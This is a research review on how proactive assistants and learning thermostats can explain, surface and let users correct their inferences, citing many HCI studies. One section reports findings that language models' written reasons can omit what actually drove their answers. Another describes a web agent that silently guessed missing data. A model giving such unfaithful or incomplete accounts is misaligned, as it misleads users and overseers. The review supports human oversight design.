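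This does not justify an alert for every action. Woods and Sarter warned that a signal that sounds whenever automation is active may convey too much, and that a separate alarm for each problem makes it harder to pick out what matters. One clear message about a new pattern of behaviour, followed by less prominent marks on individual meetings, would fit their advice better than repeated identical notifications.

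The principle of showing what comes next also applies to assistants. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that emphasise transitions, reveal what should happen next and when, and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance. Their model was the cockpit's moving map, which shows the route ahead. A calendar could similarly show that next Friday's meeting will move to Monday, while the user can still stop the change and before any colleague receives an email. Because the assistant keeps learning, it would have to update these forecasts and tell the user when one changes.

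Woods and Sarter also criticised systems that make people either accept the automation's whole solution or take over the entire job. When the simulator task was to join a particular course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose a simpler, intermediate mode that they could set quickly from the panel. Five of the six trainees chose the more automated mode, which took longer to program. The Friday user needs similar intermediate settings, such as having the assistant suggest moves without making them, or letting it move only meetings that involve nobody outside her team.

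## Experiments on which explanations help

The cockpit studies show how easily people lose track of automation, but they don't test ways of explaining why it acted. Other researchers have tested explanations, usually by giving each group of people a different explanation of the same system and comparing how well the groups understood it.

### Why and Why Not explanations

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, ran experiments online with 211 participants. People saw examples of what a system did and then took a test of how well they understood it. The system made its choices with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Some participants got no explanation. The others got one of four kinds:

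- Why did the system do this?
- Why Not: why didn't it do something else?
- How To: what would make it do something else?
- What If: what would it do if the inputs were different?

The second experiment had 158 participants. Those who got Why explanations understood the system better and trusted it more than those who got none. People who got Why Not explanations understood it less well than the Why group but still performed adequately.

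An invented tree for the Friday assistant shows how software can generate both kinds.

1. Is the meeting on a Friday? If not, leave it.
2. Has the user declined at least two of her last three Friday invitations? If not, leave it.
3. Did her manager call the meeting? If so, leave it. Otherwise, move it to Monday.

For a Why explanation, the software lists every answer from the first question to the decision, as in "Moved because it was on a Friday, you declined two of your last three Friday invitations, and your manager didn't call it." For a Why Not explanation, it finds the route to the decision the user expected and lists only the answers that blocked that decision. If she asks why the budget meeting stayed on Friday, the software replies, "Not moved because your manager called it."

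The second message is shorter because it leaves out the conditions the meeting satisfied. That may be why people learned less about the system from Why Not explanations, although these answer the question a surprised user is most likely to have.

The test measured whether people understood the system, not whether they noticed when it had misjudged them. The Friday user could memorize this tree, predict every move, and still have to work out for herself that her two dental appointments had triggered the move. The tree goes straight from her declines to the move, without the statement "she wants Fridays free", so its explanation can be complete without mentioning the inferred preference she would need to correct.

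### What people ask an assistant

In another 2009 study, Lim and Dey used scenarios from four context-aware applications to find out what people wanted to know about them. People asked a wider range of questions than most such systems could answer. Lim and Dey later built a software toolkit that generates eight types of explanation, which would cover the following questions from the Friday user.

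| Type | What she might ask |
|---|---|
| What | What has happened to my Friday meeting? |
| Why | Why did it move? |
| Why Not | Why did the budget meeting stay? |
| How To | How do I get the assistant to leave Fridays alone? |
| What If | What would happen to an invitation from a client? |
| Inputs | What information did it use? |
| Outputs | What else could it have done? |
| Certainty | How sure was it? |

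People who live with an assistant will eventually want to change how it behaves, and the answer to a How To question tells them how to do that. Participants in an online experiment only have to understand the system, so a test of their understanding understates how much attention the How To question deserves.

*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) calls for "why now" explanations, which tell the user why an agent intervened at a particular moment. Different users also need different explanations. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, found that older adults often treated an explanation as a conversation with several turns, and that it could help them judge how urgent something was. Jain, Farzan and Lee (2023), in *Co-Designing with Users the Explanations for a Proactive Auto-Response Messaging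 Agent*, worked with users of an agent that replies to messages on their behalf. They concluded that the agent's explanations have to respect social norms because it stands between two people. The Friday assistant is in the same position when it writes to colleagues, since "she has declined two Friday meetings" might be fine to tell the user but embarrassing to tell her colleagues.

Proactive assistants may need to explain why they stayed silent as much as why they acted. For *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built SpotMe, a browser assistant that watches the screen, listens to the user thinking aloud and tracks clicks. It then stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps directly. Sixteen people used it to explore a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. They then opened an audit panel that listed SpotMe's interventions,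 some of the times it had held back, and its stated reasons for both.

Before seeing the panel, some participants mistook SpotMe's silences for delay, and one wondered, "why is it taking so long?" Afterwards, all 16 rated their agreement at 5 or higher out of 7 that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe made its choices. The panel's entries on silent decisions work as Why Not explanations, and people also used them to disagree. One participant responded "Don't stay silent next time" to one silence but accepted another.

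The panel was less successful at explaining inferences. Fifteen of the 16 found its information easy to understand, yet five questioned how SpotMe inferred their goals or needs from what it sensed. After reading that SpotMe had treated certain behaviour as a sign of confusion, one asked, "How would it know I'm confused?", which a list of clicks didn't answer. Likewise, telling the Friday user that the assistant "used your calendar" would answer the Inputs question in the table but leave out what the assistant inferred from the calendar, which is the step she is most likely to dispute.

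Explanations can also change the evidence an assistant collects. Once participants knew what SpotMe looked for, some clicked, highlighted or spoke differently so that it would understand them. This could make later inferences more accurate, but it takes effort, and one participant found the prospect tiring. The sessions took place on a researcher's computer and lasted about 90 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would continue to adapt this way.

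### The trouble with displaying doubt

An honest answer to the Certainty question about the Friday meeting would be 64%. In 2011, Lim and Dey tested how such honesty affects users' opinion of a system in a large controlled study of two applications, one that responded to location and one to sound. They varied how certain the applications were. Explanations helped when an application was highly certain, but they worsened people's impressions of it when it behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty.

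That harmful case is common for a well-calibrated assistant. If it displays 64% and is right 64% of the time, nearly two-thirds of the people who see the figure see it beside a good guess, and they may think less of the assistant as a result. A company that judges its product by satisfaction ratings therefore has a reason to hide or inflate the number. Doing so would take the warning away from the other 36%, whose meetings should not have been moved.

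*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar trade-off in people's decisions. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with the help of an AI's predictions. When they also saw the AI's probabilities, they agreed with its correct answers less often (55.0%, down from 62.5%) but answered correctly more often when it was wrong (35.0%, up from 27.5%). The probabilities made people more sceptical of correct and wrong answers by the same 7.5 points. The reported scores imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so overall accuracy fell slightly, from 48.5% to 47.0%.

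Whether this extra scepticism helps depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the same shifts applied to 100 moves proposed by the Friday assistant, of which 64 are wanted. The user would turn down about 4.8 more of the wanted moves and stop about 2.7 more of the unwanted ones. If both errors were equally bad, she would be worse off. With the earlier values of 1 for the benefit of a wanted move and 9 for the harm of an unwanted one, she would lose 4.8 in benefit and avoid 24.3 in harm. Exam questions are a poor guide to the exact size of the effect on calendars, but the reasoning supports showing doubt before an email is sent and omitting it from a notice about a desk lamp.

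An assistant can convey doubt without a percentage by stating its evidence and asking a question, such as "You declined the last two Friday invitations. Do you want Fridays kept free?" This shows the user how thin the evidence is and lets them respond. It also avoids reporting a probability that may be badly calibrated. It is unclear from Lim and Dey's finding whether people would rate an assistant lower for asking a question, as they did for a low certainty figure.

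### When a short notice is enough

People often don't want an explanation. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied everyday software that adapts to its users and whose mistakes have only minor consequences for them. The 21 people they interviewed could often make sense of such software without an explanation, and tended to expect the effort of reading one to outweigh the benefit. Fourteen people then kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

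This is good evidence against explaining everything, but at the same rate, the user of an assistant that acts ten times a day would still want about five explanations a week. Demand may also have been low because of the kind of explanations people expected. Lim (2012) concluded in *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* that people are willing to use well-designed explanations, and that these can improve both understanding and trust.

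A field study of home heating suggests when people look at explanations. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, gave 18 people in ten households a heating application called Squid, which learned what temperature they wanted at different energy prices. It modelled each household's preferences as a straight line defined by two numbers: the temperature people would choose if energy were free, and how much they would lower it as the price rose. Interactive charts showed the line and how each manual adjustment had changed it, and a log described the changes in words.

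Over seven weeks, the participants engaged only a little with these explanations. When the researchers staged attacks on the application by adding false training data or manipulating the prices it used, some participants turned to the explanations to work out what was wrong. Most people won't study even one of the simplest learned models for its own sake, but they need to be able to find its explanation when something seems wrong, such as when their bedroom is unexpectedly cold.

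A short notice with a way to ask for more fits this pattern. "Budget meeting moved to Monday. Undo. Why?" is enough if the user will see it in time, the undo reverses everything, and nobody else has heard about the move. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, found that its participants also wanted explanations in layers, with the details hidden until they asked for them.

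Notice of an action can't be optional, though. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a participant who had left an agent's action previews off and didn't realise that it had added four croissants to the shopping cart. The participant needed to know what the agent had done before its reasons could be useful.

Bunt and colleagues studied systems whose mistakes have minor consequences, so their findings may not cover the Friday assistant when it emails six people. As the cockpit studies suggested, the assistant should also give a fuller message the first time it acts on a new inferred preference. A message like "Moved to Monday because you seem to want Fridays free" would let the user correct the assistant before it has moved a month of meetings.

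### When the stated reason is not the cause

Unlike today's assistants, the decision tree and Squid's straight line explain their decisions with the rules they follow. If the tree reports that a meeting moved because the manager didn't call it, changing the organiser to the manager would have kept it on Friday. A language model has no comparable rule to print out. When it writes "because you declined the last two Fridays", it is generating more text, and what produced that sentence may not be what moved the meeting. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what led to the output.

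Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasons didn't mention the pattern. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2025 in models trained to reason at length before answering. They put hints in the questions, and in many settings the models that used a hint acknowledged it less than a fifth of the time. Both teams tested models that companies have since replaced, so the rates may have changed. Even so, nobody can tell just by reading a stated reason whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

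An unfaithful reason would lead the Friday user to correct the wrong evidence. Suppose the assistant moved the meeting because of an old email in which she said she envied a friend's four-day week, but it cited the two meetings she had declined. She explains that she declined both for dental appointments, and the assistant discards them as evidence. It still moves the following Friday's meeting, because her correction didn't change the belief it had formed from the email.

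Designers can recover some of the decision tree's reliability by storing each inferred preference as a separate entry and letting the assistant move meetings only when such an entry exists. A notice can then cite the entry, and the user can delete it to stop the moves. Ordinary software would enforce this rule, so the user wouldn't have to rely on the model's own explanation of why it moved a meeting. But the entry still wouldn't show why the model had written it.

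Developers can test the earlier step by removing the two declines from the record and running the inference again. If the model still infers that she wants Fridays free, the declines were not the only cause and may not have been a cause at all. This test requires an extra run of the model for each piece of evidence, which is reasonable before sending a first email to colleagues but excessive before adjusting a lamp.

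### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even a faithful explanation could do harm if it persuades people to accept a wrong guess. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

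| What the group saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. Their figures only partly support this, since the full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged and the one-sided argument raised it by four points. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

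The participants' ratings cast more doubt on whether users can recognise a faithful explanation. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided argument after the first model had answered, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answer.

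In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, explanations written by a language model raised how often people agreed with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and how often they recovered from wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. These explanations raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, while explanations by human experts raised it only to 55.5%.

The difference may depend on whether readers could check the explanation. An LSAT question contains the argument to be analysed, so a careful reader can compare the explanation with the text, but someone who can't do the physics has nothing to compare it with. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure based on this idea, which scores a justification by whether it helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they rarely let people verify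 the answer.

By that standard, an inferred preference is unusually easy to check. The Friday user knows better than anyone whether she wants Fridays free, so a plain statement of the belief may help her more than a paragraph defending it. She is much less able to judge the assistant's account of how it formed that belief. If she likes the result, she may not look closely at either. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning that contained errors and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. When trust was higher, people noticed fewer errors.

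Agents make checking harder because they take a long series of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only half of those participants noticed, although the agent had kept a full record of its steps.

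The second study compared three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which helps explain the ranking.

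In the third study, the researchers tested a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the record. People who spotted a wrong result took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. But people who accepted a wrong result were more confident in that judgment with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64.

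Results were more encouraging when the explanation appeared next to the change it described. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that explains each step in place. Participants reported that they could identify its changes more easily than an ordinary agent's, and the explanations helped them catch problems they would otherwise have missed. A spreadsheet user can look at the formula while reading about it. For the Friday user, the closest equivalent is a note on the moved meeting, with the old time still visible.

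Pausing before an action may help users more than even a good explanation of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents. The choice of method had a larger effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on their ability to correct them. For example, requiring an assistant to ask before it emails colleagues prevents some mistakes that its user would never have found in a log.

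The list of assumptions is still the most useful idea here for a proactive assistant, because an inferred preference is an assumption about the user. Several participants in the third study wanted to edit the agent's assumptions and have the edits change what it did. This would let users correct the model through its explanations, but they would also need a way to decide how broadly each edit applies. One SpotMe user wanted feedback on a single decision to shape similar decisions later. Another noticed that an earlier complaint seemed to have influenced whether SpotMe stayed silent later, and didn't want a reaction to one moment to become a rule.

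## Learning thermostats and abandoned smart homes

The first Nest thermostat could turn a one-time temperature change into a daily setting. It went on sale in October 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from people's temperature changes, then kept revising it. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature when the motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. Owners could change the temperature or edit the schedule on the wall unit, a phone or a website.

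Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 American households that had installed a Nest. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. Each week, these households sent in screenshots of the thermostat's schedule.

These households were unusual. The Nest cost $249 when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40, and its owners tended to be affluent and skilled with technology. In 18 of the 19 homes, a man was mainly in charge of it. Such owners probably tried harder than most people would to work out what the thermostat was doing, so their confusion is better evidence of how other people would fare than their satisfaction is. Most were satisfied overall, chiefly with the controls and the phone app. Nine people found the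 learning good enough and eight found it poor. One household had abandoned its Nest, for reasons the paper doesn't give.

### Three attempts to correct a thermostat

One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter had come to visit, and the family turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The thermostat correctly recorded the change but wrongly inferred that they wanted the lower setting every day. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said. The device gave him no way to explain that the change was for a guest.

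Another owner did have a learned schedule he could correct. After a week of playing with his new Nest, he looked at the schedule and found it "all over the map". He erased it and limited himself to about three changes a day. After nine months of use, he told the researchers that the thermostat had stopped learning once he deleted the temporary changes it had stored. He had entered every setting by hand since then. He didn't know why the learning had stopped and thought it was probably his own fault.

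He had corrected the model, but the correction had a side effect that nothing on the device explained. People who fear that deleting one wrong inference will turn off all learning have a reason to leave wrong inferences in place. An assistant should therefore show what a deletion will change before the user confirms it.

A third man was working at home in Arizona when he noticed the house getting warm. Auto-Away had come on, and the temperature had reached about 80°F (27°C). He set it back to 73°F (23°C) and turned Auto-Away off. Unsure that this would work, he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning Auto-Away off but left it off because he expected it to fail again.

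This man could undo the action in seconds, but the only way he found to deal with the inference behind it was to disable the whole feature.

Owners also invented explanations when the thermostat gave none. When Auto-Away came on by mistake, one owner had often pressed the device to show that he was home. When the feature later came on less often than he wanted, he suspected he had pressed the device too much. Months later, he concluded that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting people. Depending on which theory he acted on, he would have stopped correcting the device or moved it to another wall.

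### Telling a system what to forget

Turning the dial doesn't show whether a person wants the change to last for the next hour, for this evening or for every evening from now on. The Nest kept some changes too long and dropped others too soon. It made a guest's temperature setting part of the routine, while another participant, who had set 75°F for the evening, complained that the thermostat changed the setting back.

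Yang and Newman doubted that more sensors or better models would solve this, because some preferences change, some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They made three proposals but did not test them.

With exception flagging, the system learns from every change unless someone marks it as an exception. The father could have lowered the temperature for his daughter and flagged the change. Yang and Newman expected this to be easy to build, but they were less sure that people would always recognise an exception when they made it. Exceptions may be easier to spot in hindsight, but then the device has to prompt people to review past changes, and Yang and Newman didn't know when or how it should do so.

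Flagging also depends on people knowing what the system learns from. Nest owners had a device marketed as a learning thermostat, but the Friday user couldn't have flagged her dental appointments because she didn't know that declining a meeting counted as evidence.

Incidental intelligibility means explaining the system in small pieces, during tasks people are already doing. As someone turns the dial, a thermostat might display "72° every weekday evening from now on". The proposal suits owners who wanted to understand their Nest only when something went wrong. Households that tried the Squid heating application had the same preference. Yang and Newman recognised that people might not value such explanations much, and that even a brief one takes some attention. They still thought the explanations worthwhile because owners adapted to the Nest once they understood even part of it. The man who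 limited himself to three changes a day had worked out that the thermostat was recording whatever he did.

A system designed for constrained engagement needs occasional, thoughtful input from its owner and some monitoring of the results, but it keeps both demands small. People know things that a thermostat can't sense, for example that five guests are coming to dinner. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly got this right, because its appealing design made people want to check and adjust it. They worried more that somebody who enjoys attending to one thermostat may not enjoy attending to dozens or hundreds of devices that each need a little thought.

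### When owners stopped looking

Over time, people paid less attention to even a single thermostat. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households, 12 to 21 months after they installed their Nests. Many couldn't remember when they had last checked their schedules, and only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy.

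When the researchers asked the households to look at their current schedules and energy records, people in four of the nine were surprised. The man who had walked past his thermostat every hour now used its Away setting when he left for the weekend. He discovered that this setting cooled the house to 80°F, which used more energy than letting it warm up to 85°F (29°C), as he did when he was out on ordinary days.

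In another home, the air conditioning ran during a weekend away, even though the husband had checked his phone after leaving and seen that the Nest was in Away mode. In a third, a woman explained that the Nest sensed when the family was home and adjusted itself to suit them, but her husband then found that one of their two thermostats had no schedule. Another owner said he had faith in his Nest because it was computerised and fancy and "it lights up when you put your hand near it."

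People can be inattentive to conventional thermostats too. Yang and colleagues also followed 16 people who had them, one of whom reviewed her settings only twice a year, before summer and before winter. But a person had chosen those settings, whereas people with a learning thermostat can stop checking a schedule that the device created.

In the earlier calculation, undo did little to justify acting on a doubtful guess unless people noticed nearly every mistake. The follow-up doesn't show what share of mistakes these households noticed, and nine households are very few. It does suggest that mistakes last when nobody is there to feel the result, as in both weekend cases, when the house was empty. Someone in bed will notice a cold bedroom the same night but may never learn that the living room was cool all weekend. An assistant's email to a colleague is more like the cool living room, because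 the user isn't there when the colleague reads it. A system that counted these owners' silence as approval would also have raised its confidence in settings that nobody had looked at.

Yang and colleagues suggested that schedules could expire after a while, or that the thermostat could periodically ask people to choose between their current schedule and a better one. Expiry would suit inferred preferences too. For example, the assistant's belief that the Friday user wants Fridays free could lapse after two months unless she confirmed it. This would add a question every two months but limit how long an unnoticed mistake could continue.

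### Overrides in Californian homes

The Nest studies relied on reports from a few enthusiasts. Much larger experiments in California measured how people used a smart thermostat and how it affected their energy consumption. *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 1,385 households that volunteered in 2012 and 2013. About half, chosen at random, were offered a free Honeywell thermostat, and 73% of those had it installed. The others kept their existing thermostats.

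The Honeywell device followed schedules that people set themselves and could override from a phone. Unlike the Nest, it did not infer their preferred temperatures from their behaviour. The experiments therefore show what people do when overriding is easy, but not how well a machine learns from their overrides.

Over 18 months, the thermostats had no clear effect on energy use. The meter readings ruled out, with 95% confidence, average savings above 4.3% for electricity and 2.9% for gas. Manufacturers had cited studies that put the savings at 10% to 23%. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), a later version of the paper by Brandon and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion.

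They attributed the gap to how people used the devices. Users programmed sensible schedules, with typical temperatures in line with the US Department of Energy's advice. But they overrode those schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house cooler in summer or warmer in winter.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the thermostats saved nothing. In northern California, households that scheduled more settings than the median used about 10% less gas, while the rest saved nothing. But households chose how much to schedule, so those that scheduled more may have differed in other ways. Households showed no clear saving whether they overrode the thermostat more or less often than the median. Only the tenth that overrode it most often clearly differed, using about 0.4 therms more gas a day, against a baseline of about 1.5 in homes without the new thermostat.

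These overrides give a learning system conflicting instructions, and it must choose which to follow. Suppose someone programs 78°F for summer afternoons to save money, then turns the temperature down to 74°F on a hot day. She chose both settings, but a thermostat that learns from her adjustments will drift towards 74°F, because people adjust it when they are uncomfortable and rarely when they are pleased with their bill. Yang and colleagues raised the same concern about the Nest. All the owners in their study had named saving energy as one reason for getting it, yet it learned from changes they often made for comfort.

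The Honeywell thermostat addressed part of this problem by asking users whether to make a change permanent when they overrode the schedule with a setting that used less energy. This distinguishes temporary changes from lasting ones while the person still has the reason in mind. Unlike exception flagging, it doesn't rely on users remembering to mark unusual cases.

But the thermostat asked only about changes that saved energy, so the question also steered people towards its designers' goal. An assistant could steer its user the same way by asking "Always do this?" after she accepts a purchase but never after she refuses one.

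### Suggesting a schedule and letting people choose

ThermoCoach, a research system, prompted users for approval before it changed anything. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) draws on a trial in 36 Virginia homes in summer 2014. Every home had a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, another used its automatic features, and a third programmed it by hand but also received ThermoCoach's suggestions.

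1. For six weeks, motion sensors and Bluetooth tags recorded when people were at home.
2. From these records, the software estimated how likely the home was to be occupied at each time of day.
3. It kept the household's usual temperatures but let the house get warmer when it was probably empty.
4. It emailed the household its current schedule beside three alternatives. Each alternative came with an estimated saving of 5%, 7% or 10% and a short forecast of how comfort would change.
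5. The household could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

The homes that received suggestions saved 4.7% more energy than those that programmed by hand and 12.4% more than those that used the Nest's automation. Only 13 homes received suggestions, so a few unusual households could have produced much of the difference. ThermoCoach also had better evidence about when people were out, because the Nest built its schedule from temperature changes. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of letting people choose from the benefit of better sensors. Researchers would have to give two groups the same sensors, then apply the schedule automatically in one group and only suggest it in the other.

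The households' responses are better evidence for suggesting schedules. Eight of the 13 adopted a new schedule, including all six that had kept one temperature all day before the email. Those six switched to schedules that saved energy when they were out or asleep. In the other two groups, nine homes also kept one temperature all day, and none changed. One man, who had grown up believing that a constant temperature was most efficient, tried the mildest alternative because it let him experiment "without fear of putting in a completely inappropriate setting".

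People also caught mistakes before they took effect. ThermoCoach based its suggestions on whether people were home, but 25 of the 36 homes had pets. One household kept its rabbits at 79°F (26°C) during the day and rejected a suggestion of 87°F (31°C). Another refused warmer nights because a woman there was already having hot flashes. Four homes edited a suggested schedule before activating it, one of them because of a fish tank. Occupancy sensors could not have detected these needs, and an automatic system would have raised the temperature before the family could object.

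Approving a schedule at the start did not protect people from every mistake. One woman accepted a schedule without realising that it would let the house reach 83°F (28°C). Whenever she saw that figure on the thermostat, she turned it down, but she never thought to check the schedule and only discovered the cause in her final interview. In another home, a fault prevented the new schedule from starting, and the household didn't find out until its final interview either.

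The woman herself suggested a follow-up email that would point out that she kept overriding the schedule and offer a different one. This would be a good rule for proactive assistants in general. One override may mean only that today is unusual, but after several similar ones the assistant has reason to ask about the preference it inferred. If the Friday user has dragged three meetings back, the assistant should ask whether she wants Fridays free before it moves a fourth.

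Yang and colleagues emailed their suggestions only once, so the trial doesn't show whether people would keep reading the emails if they came regularly. Even with a single email, two participants said they had been too busy, and one of them didn't remember receiving it.

### One thermostat, several people

A thermostat records what temperature was set and when, but not who set it. *When Smart Devices Are Stupid* (He, Martinez and colleagues) reports a July 2018 survey of 72 smart-device owners about their bad experiences. One respondent's husband liked to keep the house "like a fridge", while the respondent wanted to be able to afford the electricity. Their Nest thermostat learned from both of them, and the respondent was constantly changing what it had learned.

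A thermostat that learns from two people can arrive at a schedule that suits neither, even if each sets the temperature they want. For example, if one keeps choosing 68°F and the other 76°F, it might settle on the average, 72°F. Sharing a home also makes overrides harder to interpret. When a person living alone reverses what the software did, the software has probably made a mistake, but in a shared home, one person may be reversing what the other asked for. Brandon and colleagues had records of nearly four million events from the Californian thermostats but couldn't tell which member of a household had made a change.

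One of Yang and Newman's participants set his schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family. He thought they set the temperature needlessly high or low and often forgot to adjust it before going out. His manual schedule settled the disagreement in favour of the person who had installed the device. Yang and Newman noticed that other household members were often less interested in the Nest and used it like their old thermostat, so it learned partly from people who weren't trying to teach it.

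He and colleagues proposed that devices detect conflicting preferences, guide the household towards a fair resolution, and forget a visitor's preferences after the visitor leaves. A device might detect the departure from a drop in the number of phones connected to the home network. This could have helped the father whose daughter came to stay, but it would also mean monitoring guests, who have not agreed to it.

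An assistant that reads a shared family calendar has the same problem. It would need to record whose behaviour it inferred each preference from, and ask before applying one person's preference to another person's schedule.

### Why people give devices up

Wrong guesses annoy people, but they may not be the main reason people abandon devices. In *Why We Use and Abandon Smart Devices*, Koehler, Lazar and colleagues (2015) offered 17 people recruited at a technology company up to $1,000 each to buy devices to help with a personal goal, such as reducing neck pain or getting better at basketball. Most chose wearable devices such as activity trackers and smart watches. After about two months, the researchers asked what had become of 49 devices, including some that participants had obtained in other ways.

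| Status after about two months | Devices |
|---|---|
| In use at least four days a week | 10 |
| In use only for an ordinary function, such as an alarm | 5 |
| Not in use, but the owner planned to use it again | 11 |
| Not in use, with no plan to use it again | 22 |
| Not yet delivered | 1 |

The paper reports that owners abandoned almost 80% of the devices, but that figure must include devices they planned to use again. They had given up 45% of the devices for good.

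Koehler and colleagues found three main reasons why people stopped using their devices. Some felt the device was meant for somebody else, such as an athlete or a person who needed to lose a lot of weight. Others learned nothing useful from the device's data, or didn't know what to do with a number such as their heart rate. And many tired of charging, pairing and calibrating. One man forgot to charge his device one day and never charged it again. Others felt relieved once they had gone a few days without one.

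None of these reasons was a wrong inference about what people wanted. The closest case was a man who had used a heart-rate monitor to manage his anxiety and stopped relying on it after hearing that it was inaccurate, but he doubted its measurements. The study was unlikely to find many wrong inferences because most of the devices reported data rather than acting on a guess about the wearer's preferences.

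For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and must be useful for them to keep using it. This again suggests that people abandon devices more because of poor fit and low usefulness than because of mistaken guesses.

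The survey by He and colleagues covered bad experiences, whether or not people gave up the device. The most common complaint was network and power failures, which had frustrated 25 of the 72 respondents. Some owners who lost contact with a security camera feared a break-in or a hacker when the cause was a power cut. Respondents also complained about learning features, including a Nest that couldn't cope with a family's irregular hours, but He and colleagues didn't count how many did. They asked about each kind of problem in turn, which would have prompted people to recall some experiences more than others.

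On this evidence, wrong inferences are a minor reason people abandon devices, well behind maintenance, poor fit and low usefulness. The clearest case of mistaken learning pushing someone towards giving up a device comes from one person, the father who was thinking of uninstalling his Nest.

Counting abandoned devices can understate the harm, however. The man who turned off Auto-Away kept his thermostat, so a study of abandonment would record him as a satisfied owner even though he had abandoned the part that made guesses. To learn how much damage wrong inferences do, a company would need to count the people who disable its assistant's proactive features as well as those who close their accounts.

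People also can't easily replace guesses with instructions of their own. Fifty-nine of He and colleagues' respondents had never written a rule for their devices, such as one that turns the lights off at ten. The most common reason was a lack of programming experience, although the tools don't require any. Some also feared breaking the system. A correction screen that looks like a list of rules to edit could put off the same people.

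### How households control their devices now

Households with many smart devices now have several ways to control each one, which affects where they can see and correct errors. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey answers from 43 people who owned at least four smart devices and interviews with eight of them. The interviews ended in March 2024, so they describe homes run through hubs and voice assistants and predate the personal agents of 2026.

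People moved between three forms of control. For everyday tasks, they often used a central system such as Google Home or Amazon Alexa, especially if they owned many devices. For detailed settings, they used the manufacturer's app. When the system or app failed, they went to the device and pressed a button or switched it off and on again.

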